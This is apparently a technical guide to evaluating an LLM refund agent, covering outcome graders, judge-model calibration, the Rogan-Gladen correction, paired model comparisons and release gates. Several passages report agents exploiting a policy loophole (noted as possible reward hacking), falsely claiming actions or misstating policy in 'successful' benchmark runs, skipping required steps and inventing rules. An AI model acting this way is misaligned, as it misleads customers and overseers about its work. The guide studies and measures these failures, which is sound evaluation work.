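Suppose a grader requires the agent to look up the order before it searches the policy. An agent that searched the policy first and still refunded the right amount would fail, although the difference wouldn't matter to the customer. Anthropic found that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls made tests too rigid, because agents often find valid routes that the designers hadn't thought of. It recommends usually grading what the agent produced instead.

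Outcome graders can also be too rigid. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-Bench task in which a customer with a basic-economy ticket wanted to move a flight. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to such tickets, so the benchmark treated refusal as the correct response. But the policy lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin, and lets passengers in other cabins change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 used this loophole to upgrade the ticket and then move the flight, which cost more but got the customer what they wanted. It failed the task because the grader accepted only an unchanged booking.

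Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever way around a restriction could count as reward hacking, in which a model exploits the wording of a rule or goal. The airline's policy didn't make clear whether the loophole was allowed. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's safety report on the model, which says the model stopped using the loophole when the testers added that the policy was meant to prevent any route to a change.

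Other tasks in the benchmark have the same problem. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline policy clause by clause and concluded that gaps or ambiguities affected seven of the 50 tasks. Without those seven, GPT-5's success rate rose from 60.0% to 64.5%, while two other models gained less than a point each. Which readings of a policy are defensible is partly a matter of opinion, but τ³-Bench's developers independently revised all seven tasks. Two of the tasks depend on the cabin upgrade, and the developers allowed the workaround in one and ruled it out in the other without changing the policy. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both.

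The shop's policy could have a similar gap. If the shop exchanges sale items but doesn't refund them, an agent might exchange a sale toaster for a full-price one and then refund that. The shop should decide whether to allow this and state its decision in the policy before anyone writes the task.

A grader that checks only the outcome can also miss bad conduct by the agent. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to check τ-Bench transcripts from three models for violations such as false statements about the policy or claims about actions the agent never took. They report that 27% to 78% of the benchmark's successes contained such violations. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 transcripts with a perfect τ²-Bench score contained at least one breach of procedure, such as skipping a required tool.

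Both studies used automatic checkers and older models and counted minor breaches along with serious ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents harm customers. They are still a good reason to read some successful transcripts. The shop grades the outcome by default and checks a step only when the step itself matters. For example, the agent must not announce a refund before the payment tool has confirmed it, even if the payment later goes through.

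### Calibrating a judge model

The shop's judge for made-up rules compares the agent's reply with the policy and outputs pass or fail. Before relying on it, the shop needs to know how often it fails good replies and how often it passes bad ones. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails.

Drupal's *Trusting your judges* points out that a single agreement rate can make a useless judge look good. If 90% of replies are good, a judge that passes every reply will agree with the expert 90% of the time, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

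Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* advises having a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. The team may put 10% to 20% of them in the judge's prompt. Then they use another 40% to 45% to refine the judge and hold back the rest for one final test.

The head of customer service labels 180 replies, half of them good and half bad. (These labels and the results below are invented.) The pilot sample contained only four made-up rules, so to find more, the engineers search the other transcripts and ask the agent new questions that the policy doesn't cover. They use 20 replies as examples and 80 to refine the judge, and set 80 aside. If the criteria drift later, somebody will have to review the labels too.

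The engineers run the judge on the 80 development replies, read its mistakes, rewrite its prompt and try again. They stop when both rates exceed 90%, the target in skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*. The judge is then right about 37 of the 40 good replies and 37 of the 40 bad ones. On the unseen replies, it passes 38 of the 40 good ones but fails only 32 of the 40 bad ones, so its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 80%.

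Some of the drop in specificity may be chance, and some probably comes from fitting the prompt too closely to the development replies. If the engineers rewrite the prompt to catch the eight bad replies it missed, they will need newly labeled replies to measure the new version fairly. They decide to keep the judge as it is and correct for its errors.

### Correcting the pass rate

The judge passes two groups of replies: good ones that it recognises and bad ones that it misses. The pass rate it reports is therefore

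observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

where "true" is the pass rate that the expert would give. Collecting the terms that contain it gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the shop's judge, a true pass rate of 70% appears as 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 72.5%. A true rate of 90% appears as 87.5%, so an improvement of 20 points looks like 15. The judge overstates true rates below 80% and understates those above. Putting 72.5% into the last formula gives (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, which is the true rate of 70%.

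*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to judge models. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It suits the shop because the labelled sample only has to supply the judge's error rates on good and on bad replies, so half of the labelled replies can be bad even if bad replies are much rarer in the eval. The bad replies in the sample should still resemble those the judge will grade later.

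Forty replies of each kind give only a rough estimate of those error rates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n independent trials, t is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. The labelled sample has m₁ good replies and m₀ bad ones. Unlimited trials would remove the first term, but a corrected rate of 70% would still have a standard error of about 4 points, so a 95% interval would extend about 8 points either way.

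Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. In each of 100 random splits, the researchers used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's errors. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

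The shop could also skip the judge and have the expert grade 80 randomly chosen replies. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error is about 3.4 points with expert grading alone and 4.2 with the corrected judge, even with unlimited trials. If the true rate is 70%, the judge does better, with a standard error of 4.1 points against 5.1 for the expert alone. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human grading with the same number of labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

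The main saving comes with the next version of the agent, when the shop can reuse the judge's error rates instead of having an expert grade another 80 replies. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions.

### What sways a judge model

There is good reason to doubt that it will, since judges react to features of a reply other than its quality. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of answers in which one was better and changed something that should not affect the verdict. They counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that change when the same prompt is sent twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024.

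Other biases remain. When the researchers padded the better answer with extra words, all five newer judges marked it down too often. Emotional tone still swayed them. On mathematics and science questions, the changes reduced the newer judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%.

Judges can be biased in different directions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Switching judges may therefore change a team's scores even if the agent stays the same.

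Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The language models from 2026 cost 37 times as much at the median, and most of the decision models were also more consistent. But swapping the answers affected all eight decision models, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

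GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made the answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be justified. All the tests compared two answers, but the shop's judge grades one reply at a time. The shop can test its own judge by adding a sentence of sympathy to twenty good replies and checking whether any verdict changes.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. This matters to the shop because its three shortlisted models come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its judge may well come from one of these companies. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research on this preference and on how easily it can be confused with differences in quality, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. The expert's labels can help separate bias from quality. If the judge passes a larger share of one model's bad replies than of another's,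 better quality can't be the reason.

### When the correction fails

If a team uses the same error rates for two versions, the correction formula divides the observed gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For any judge better than chance, this widens the gap but never changes which version is ahead. If the judge's errors differ between the versions, the observed gap may already be wrong, and the correction enlarges the error.

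Suppose versions A and B both have a true pass rate of 80%. When B makes up a rule, it also cites a section of the policy, and the judge catches only 50% of these replies instead of 80%. The judge then passes 80% of A's replies and 86% of B's (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50). Correcting B's score with A's error rates raises it to 88%, which widens B's false lead from 6 points to 8.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger error with real models. The judge, Mistral Large, graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under four methods.

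| Method | Estimated lead (true lead: 4.8 points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ estimates each model's score from its labelled answers, then adjusts the estimate using the judge's verdicts, giving the verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. In this case, it identified the better model but overestimated that model's lead.

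The formula was still unreliable with separate error rates because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. In that case the formula divides by 0.09, which turns a one-point error in the observed rate into an 11-point error. The formula can also give impossible results, such as correcting an observed pass rate of 97% to about 103% with the shop's judge. Such a result suggests that the judge's error rates are too rough or no longer fit the replies.

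Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and reporting them, with intervals, next to any corrected score. If these rates clearly differ between models, the team shouldn't use one shared set to correct the scores. A shared set can give a misleading comparison even when the rates look similar. On mathematics questions, the rates for Gemma and Qwen didn't clearly differ and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero.

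When the shop changes the model behind its agent, the head of customer service therefore has to label some of the new model's replies. If the judge does badly on them, it is safer to have a person check every reply in the eval for made-up rules. For 40 tasks, this should take no more than a day or two.

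## Comparing models and versions on the application's own tasks

The shop can now compare its three shortlisted models on its own tasks, and later use the same procedure to compare two versions of a prompt. The engineers first expand the eval from 40 tasks to 200, using more of the old support emails, because two good models may differ by only a few points and 40 tasks are too few to detect that difference.

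### Setting up the comparison

Each candidate attempts the same 200 tasks several times, with the same starting data, simulated customer and graders. The engineers alternate between candidates so that a slowdown on the shop's test servers affects all of them.

The prompt should differ between models, because the shop worded it to make up for one model's habits. Suppose that model often skipped the policy search, so an engineer wrote that the agent must ALWAYS search the policy. A model that never needed the reminder might then repeat the search before every message, which would slow the chat without improving any decision. According to Anthropic, teams with evals can learn a new model's strengths, tune their prompts and upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

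Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* gives results from March 2026 for coding agents on 21 tasks involving Next.js, a framework for building websites. GPT-5.4 passed 86% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71%. With an added file of instructions, GPT-5.4 passed 95% and Opus passed 100%. That 5-point gap is a single task, but a team that had tested only without the file might have rejected Opus for a weakness that instructions could fix.

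The engineers therefore spend one day on each model, adapting the prompt with practice tasks that aren't among the 200. If they spent a week on one model and an hour on another, the scores would partly reflect the difference in effort. They can also run every model with the old prompt to learn how well each would perform if an outage forced them to switch overnight.

They also record the cost and duration of every trial. A vendor's price list isn't enough to compare costs, because models differ in how many tokens and steps they use. The coding-tool company Cursor publishes costs alongside scores on its own eval, CursorBench. The table shows some of the figures for CursorBench 4.1.

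| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 | 295 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 55.8% | $7.64 | 101 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, low | 47.9% | $7.96 | 121 |

Gemini 4 Argon cost slightly more at low effort than at medium, and scored 8 points lower. The higher cost may be because it took more steps at low effort, and an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. For the refund agent, the shop also records how long the slowest 5% of conversations take, since a few very long waits may not be apparent from the average.

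### How much of a lead could be chance

The results below are invented, so the two best candidates appear only as A and B. Each has attempted the 200 tasks once.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 142 | 22 |
| A fails | 12 | 24 |

A passes 164 of the 200 tasks (82%) and B passes 154 (77%), so A leads by 5 points. But the shop cares about future customers, and another 200 requests would have produced a somewhat different lead. This variation is called sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an eval's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks and uses standard statistics to estimate the error.

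The best method compares the models task by task. A task counts as +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both get the same result. The average of these differences, d̄, is A's lead of 0.05. Its standard error is

SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

where dᵢ is the difference on task i and n is the number of tasks. For these results, that is very close to

SE ≈ √[((22 + 12)/200 − 0.05²) / 200] = √(0.1675/200) ≈ 0.029

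or 2.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −0.7 to +10.7 points.

Someone who knew only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from separate sets of tasks:

SE = √(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.77 × 0.23/200) ≈ 0.040

This unpaired interval runs from −2.9 to +12.9. It is wider because it accounts for the possibility that one model was given easier tasks, which can't happen when both models attempt the same tasks. Without pairing, the shop would need nearly twice as many tasks for the same precision.

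The paired interval includes zero, so the models may be equally good. It also includes a 10-point lead for A, so the shop shouldn't conclude that they perform the same. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one model is better, which is often what a team choosing between two models wants to know. If the shop starts with no view about which model will win more of the tasks they disagree on, the probability that A is better is about 95%. (The interval still includes zero because it leaves out only 2.5% at each end.)

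Whether that is enough depends on the price. Suppose A costs 9 cents per conversation and B costs 4 cents. At the pilot's pace of 1,400 conversations every two weeks, A would cost $1,820 more per year. If its lead is really 5 points and customers' requests resemble the eval, A would handle 1,820 more conversations correctly. Each extra success would then cost $1, which is probably less than an employee's time would cost. If the lead is really 1 point, each extra success would cost $5.

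Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks a team needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point lead, with results as variable as these, the shop would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1675 / 0.05² ≈ 525 tasks

with one trial each. A 3-point lead would take about 1,460. With the original 40 tasks, the interval would have extended almost 13 points either way.

### What repeated trials add

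Running each task five times is easier than writing hundreds of new tasks, and it gives the shop 1,000 results per model. But putting n = 1,000 into the formula would be a mistake, because five attempts at the headphones task don't show how the models handle toasters. The resulting interval would be too narrow. If A still led by 5 points, it would shrink to about 2.5 points either way and exclude zero. The same applies to public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three attempts at each of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, so the 198 trials cover only 66 different tasks.

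Extra trials do help, because part of the sampling error comes from luck on individual runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. With K trials per task,

variance of the lead = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

More trials reduce only the second term. For A and B, the two variances add up to 0.1675. If a third of that is data variance (another invented figure), five trials per task would narrow the interval from ±5.7 points to ±3.9, and no number of trials would bring it below ±3.3. To calculate the interval from real results, the engineers average each model's five results on each task, subtract one model's average from the other's, and apply the paired formula to the 200 differences.

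Wang measured both kinds of noise for many model pairs and found that prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that agents' scores also vary between runs, with single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified differing by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

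Wang's rule of thumb helps when only overall scores are available. For two models of similar ability with one trial per task, the standard error of the lead is roughly the same as for a single score. For A, that is √(0.82 × 0.18/200), or 2.7 points, close to the 2.9 from the full calculation.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated trials, even where it makes replies more repeatable. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the random variation in its answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, which repeated trials can't reduce.

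### Near-copies and small groups

The engineers could also reach 200 tasks by taking 20 emails and making ten versions of each, with different products and prices. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how such versions affect the reliability of a score, using 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates. When each problem came from a different template, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

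A standard approximation is that grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 for the templates. If the shop's copies were as alike as that, ten per email would multiply the variance by 7.7, and 200 tasks would be worth about 26 independent ones. For SWE-bench tasks from the same software project, ρ was only about 0.04. The shop can therefore write many different tasks about late returns without losing much precision, but rewording one late return ten times adds little. If it does use copies, it should calculate what Miller calls clustered standard errors, which allow for related tasks.

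The usual formulas also become unreliable when there are few tasks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% intervals for a single model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller sets. If A passes all 20 tasks about gifts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if A could never fail such a task. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every success rate as equally likely gives an interval from 84% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues provide code for this calculation and for paired comparisons.

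### Noise from the test equipment

These formulas can't detect an error that affects one candidate throughout the comparison. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

Giving the agent up to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. With more than that, the agent could install large packages and run heavy tests, so it solved tasks it had previously failed. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

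The refund agent needs little memory, but a time limit could have a similar effect. If the test system stops every conversation after 60 seconds, a slow model will fail tasks it would have completed with more time. The shop should base the limit on how long customers will wait. The engineers should also count crashes separately and decide before the run which crashed tests they will repeat, or they may be tempted to repeat only those of the model they prefer.

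### CursorBench

Cursor's coding tool offers models from many vendors, so the company has to compare new ones regularly. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain explains how the company builds CursorBench tasks from its engineers' sessions. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. The request becomes the task and the code becomes the reference solution. Many tasks come from Cursor's private code, which lowers the risk of contamination, and Cursor refreshes the set every few months.

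The task descriptions are short because developers' requests are often short. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions one task that consists of an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent should notice. Vague requests like these have many acceptable solutions, so Cursor uses agents to grade the solutions. Like other judge models, these agents can make mistakes.

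CursorBench can rank models differently from public benchmarks. Jain reports that the small model Haiku matched or beat GPT-5 on some public benchmarks, while CursorBench separated models that developers found clearly different. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Neon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4 points on CursorBench but trailed it by 4 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The index covers much more than coding, so some disagreement is expected.

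Cursor also checks the scores against live use. It tracks several signs of whether the agent's work helped developers, and looks for changes that appear across them instead of trying to improve any single one. These checks can catch work that scores well but doesn't satisfy the developer. Cursor also runs controlled experiments, including one that removed the tool for searching code by meaning. The tool mattered most for tasks like answering questions about large codebases. According to Jain, CursorBench's rankings follow these live measures more closely than public benchmarks do.

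That is a good reason for Cursor to rely on its eval. Outsiders have less reason to, because they can't inspect the tasks and Cursor has a stake in the results. Anthropic calls the company "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model, but Cursor also sells its own Composer model and the Grok models it trains with SpaceXAI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

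*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench when all the models used default settings. Composer may work better in Cursor's harness, or it may fit Cursor's tasks too closely. On the harder tasks of CursorBench 4.0, it scored 27.7% and ranked 73rd of 81 entries in Cursor's table, though many of the other models were newer.

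Private tasks can leak as well. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier copy of Cursor's code accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size, so Cursor left out its CursorBench score. Cursor does publish unflattering results for its own models, such as Grok 4.7's score of 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1, about 17 points below the leader. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, also lists CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

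Scores from different versions of an eval aren't comparable. Version 4.1 of Cursor's eval changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 55.5% to 52.9% on version 4.0, with both at their highest listed effort, but trailed by 54.4% to 56.5% on 4.1. The changes may have caused the reversal, or it may be chance, since Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful. Terminal-Bench's maintainers require new trials whenever they change the tasks or computing resources. When the shop edits its tasks, it should likewise rerun the current agent instead of comparing a new model's score with the agent's old one.

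### How a team's own eval can mislead it

A day of tuning prompts for another model may not remove the current model's advantage, because developers have also spent months fitting the tool descriptions and harness to the current model. All the GPT-5.4 models in CAIS's comparison did better in OpenAI's harness than in a plain one, though some of that gain may have come from OpenAI's harness being better in general.

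The engineers can look for this bias in the tasks that only the current model passes. If the new model failed several of them because it misread a tool description, they should rewrite the description and rerun both models. They should give the current model's failures the same attention, or the comparison will be biased toward the new model.

The choice of tasks can favour the new model instead. The shop built some of its tasks from the pilot's 36 failed transcripts, so those tasks concentrate on the current model's weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses will do better on them than with customers. Adding randomly chosen requests makes the comparison fairer, and reading the new model's transcripts may reveal failures that the eval doesn't cover.

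Tuning a prompt repeatedly on the same tasks also inflates its score. Suppose the engineers try twenty equally good prompts, and any two of them get different results on as many tasks as A and B did. In a single run through the 200 tasks, the best of the twenty will score nearly 4 points above their average by luck. The engineers will keep that one, and may then add instructions that help only with particular tasks in the eval. JetBrains' *Agentic AI Coding Research* (2026) warns that gains may not carry over to other tasks even within the same codebase.

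The practice tasks guard against this as long as the engineers tune only on them and rarely run the 200 eval tasks. Near-copies of a task have to be kept together, either all in the practice set or all in the eval. If one version of a customer's email is a practice task and another is in the eval, the engineers are still tuning on the eval. Qiu at first split the mathematics templates within each difficulty level and found that most of the original questions behind one part also appeared in the other, in easier or harder versions.

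Easy tasks can hide a real improvement. If the current model passes 95% of them, even a perfect model can lead by only 5 points. Anthropic, which sells Claude Opus 4.5, reports that Qodo's single-attempt coding tests hid that model's gains in a similar way. The programmer Simon Willison had a comparable experience. He used a preview of Opus 4.5 for most of the work on a software release, then went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 when the preview expired and kept working at the same pace. He concluded that everyday coding was a less effective test of a new model than he had expected.

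A team whose tasks are easy may still be right to ignore the improvement. If nearly all of the shop's customers send simple requests and both models handle them equally well, the shop should buy the cheaper model. The comparison should include harder tasks if the shop wants the agent to take over cases it now passes to staff, such as a three-item order with two items returned late and one bought with a gift card.

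## Deciding which results should block a release

The shop's engineers have rewritten the agent's prompt to make its replies less stiff, and they want to release the new version on Monday. Some of its results will probably be worse than the current version's. If the engineers wait until they see the results to decide which ones matter, they will be tempted to excuse any that would delay the release. They need a release gate, which is a rule set in advance for which results block a release.

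Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends tying test results to actions such as blocking the release, reviewing it further or opening an incident. Zhou warns that without such rules, even well-designed tests may not change what a team does. Zhou also suggests having different people design, run and review the tests. At the shop, the head of customer service sets the thresholds, because the engineers who wrote the new prompt want it to pass.

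### Three kinds of condition

Some checks should block a release after a single failure. Others should block it only when a rate falls below a threshold, and some measures deserve attention without blocking anything.

A single failed check should block a release if the failure could do serious harm and the team can reasonably expect no failures in testing. The $100 limit meets both conditions, because its tests don't call the model and a single failure means that the code is broken. The shop applies the same standard to privacy in the eval, so the release stops if the agent reveals another customer's address in any trial. Passing doesn't prove that a leak can't happen, since by the rule of three even 200 conversations without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of up to 1.5%.

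A threshold suits behaviour that depends on the model, such as counting the thirty days. Even a good version sometimes miscounts, so a gate that allowed no failures would block nearly every release.

When the team can't name a level at which a measure should stop the release, it only watches that measure. Anthropic's sample eval for a support agent fails any conversation of more than ten turns, but only records the exact number of turns, the tokens and the response times. Somebody still has to look at the watched measures before the release. OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in 2025 although some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off (see the next section).

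| Check on the refund agent | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $100 limit, including split payments | Never broken | Code enforces it, and money is hard to recover |
| Access to the logged-in customer's orders only | Never broken | The shop can't undo a leak |
| No second payment for the same item | Never broken | Code enforces it |
| Tasks the agent already handles | At least 95 of 100 pass | Occasional failures are normal |
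| Requests to refuse or pass to staff | No clear fall in either group | An overall average can hide a loss |
| Made-up rules | Rate below a limit | The judge model makes mistakes, so one verdict is weak evidence |
| Attempts to refund more than $100 | Watched | The harness blocks them, but they take up staff time |
| Cost, waiting time and tone | Watched | The shop doesn't yet know what level would drive customers away |
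| Tasks the agent often fails | Watched | The team expects a low score |

If a team instead combines everything into one score, a good result on one measure can make up for a terrible one on another. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) calculates such a score as a weighted average. In its weighting for teams that care most about cost, policy compliance counts for 20%, so a version that broke the policy in every conversation but did perfectly on everything else would score 0.80. Maiorano therefore also makes policy compliance a separate condition, which a high overall score can't override.

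### Capability and regression suites

The shop's eval contains tasks that the agent almost always passes and others that it usually fails. The engineers separate them because a failure on the headphones task probably means something has gone wrong, while a failure on the three-item order with two late returns and a gift card is unsurprising.

Anthropic distinguishes capability evals, which contain difficult tasks, from regression evals, which contain tasks the agent already handles. Capability evals should start with a low pass rate so that the team can see improvement, while regression evals should have a pass rate of nearly 100% so that a drop is easy to notice. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, regularly runs a separate suite for each purpose.

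Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite, or "graduate", once the agent passes them reliably. A few successes aren't enough to show this, because an agent with an 80% chance of passing a task will pass five trials out of five 33% of the time. It will pass ten out of ten only 11% of the time, so the shop requires ten. Some tasks will still graduate by luck, so the suite's score will tend to fall a little on the next run even if nothing has changed. The engineers should therefore run the new suite again before they set its threshold.

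Once a team has fixed a failure from live use, it can add a test case for that failure straight to the regression suite. Anthropic's training guide for teams that use coding agents recommends writing an eval for each production incident and keeping it permanently. The guide suggests running the suite whenever somebody changes the agent's instructions. By default, every eval must pass before the change goes in.

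The guide's example shows why a team might want such a strict rule. An insurer's instructions to its coding agent include a line against logging whole responses, because they can contain personal data. Somebody deletes the line to shorten the file, believing that an automatic privacy check already covers it. The agent then logs a whole response, including a free-text field that contains a customer's name and phone number. The privacy check passes because nobody has labelled any of the fields as personal. A separate check for logged responses fails, and the team restores the line.

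However, a suite in which every eval must pass will often fail by chance, like the 50 flaky tests described earlier. The guide allows a lower threshold for suites of 20 to 50 evals. The shop could use one too, as long as it still blocks every release that leaks personal data.

The team also has to update or remove some regression tasks. If the shop extends its deadline to 45 days, a correct agent will fail the task that requires it to refuse on day 31. Zhou recommends freezing the regression suite so that the team can compare versions, and rerunning it after any change to the model, the prompt, the retrieval method or much of the document collection. The shop can freeze the suite between policy changes and start a new baseline after each one.

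### Succeeding once or every time

Asking for ten successes out of ten is an example of pass^k, the chance that all of k trials succeed. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials. If the trials are independent, three of them give

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

With ten trials, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is below 6%, although the agent is the same.

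A product can rely on pass@k if it has a way to identify a successful attempt. A coding tool might write three patches, run the project's tests on each and keep one that passes, although the tests could miss a fault. The refund agent can't try three refunds and keep the best one. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, because customers expect an agent to work every time. To have a 95% chance of handling three requests correctly, the refund agent would need a success rate of about 98.3% on each.

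Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k. Suppose one succeeds 75% of the time on every task, while the other always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest. The first has a pass^3 of 42% and the second 75%. The second agent may be easier to manage, because the shop's staff can handle the kinds of request that it always fails.

To estimate pass^k for one task from n trials with c successes, the engineers divide the number of ways to choose k successful trials by the number of ways to choose any k trials:

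pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With four successes in five trials, the pass^3 estimate is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. The engineers then average the estimates over all tasks.

### How often a gate makes the wrong decision

The shop's regression suite has 100 tasks, and a version must pass at least 95 of them in a single run. Even if the tasks are independent, chance will sometimes block a good version or admit a bad one. If each task passes with probability p, the chance of getting through the gate is the chance of at most five failures:

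P(admitted) = Σ C(100, j) × (1 − p)ʲ × p¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to 5

The gate wrongly blocks a version with a true rate of 97% about 8% of the time, and it lets through a version with a true rate of 92% about 18% of the time.

The shop can reduce one of these errors by moving the threshold, but the other then grows. If it required only 94 passes, the gate would block the 97% version about 3% of the time but admit the 92% version 30% of the time. Requiring 96 would change these figures to 18% and 9%. More tasks reduce both errors:

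| Tasks | Passes needed | Blocks a version with a true rate of 97% | Admits a version with a true rate of 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 8% | 18% |
| 200 | 190 | 4% | 7% |
| 400 | 380 | 1% | 1% |

Adding tasks doesn't help much when a version's true rate is at the threshold. If that rate is exactly 95%, the gate admits the version 62% of the time with 100 tasks and 56% with 400. The shop should therefore set the threshold between a rate it would be happy with and one it would clearly reject, and accept that whether versions in between pass will depend partly on luck.

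Reruns weaken a gate just as they weaken a single test. With up to three tries, the 92% version passes about 45% of the time. Submitting a trivial prompt edit as a new version has the same effect. A team that wants a second run after a narrow failure should combine the two runs and require 190 passes out of 200.

### Agreeing on a tolerable loss

A fixed threshold doesn't show whether the new version is worse than the current one. The success rate could fall from 99% to 96% and the new version would still usually pass. So the shop also compares the two versions on all 200 tasks of its eval, using the paired method from the previous section.

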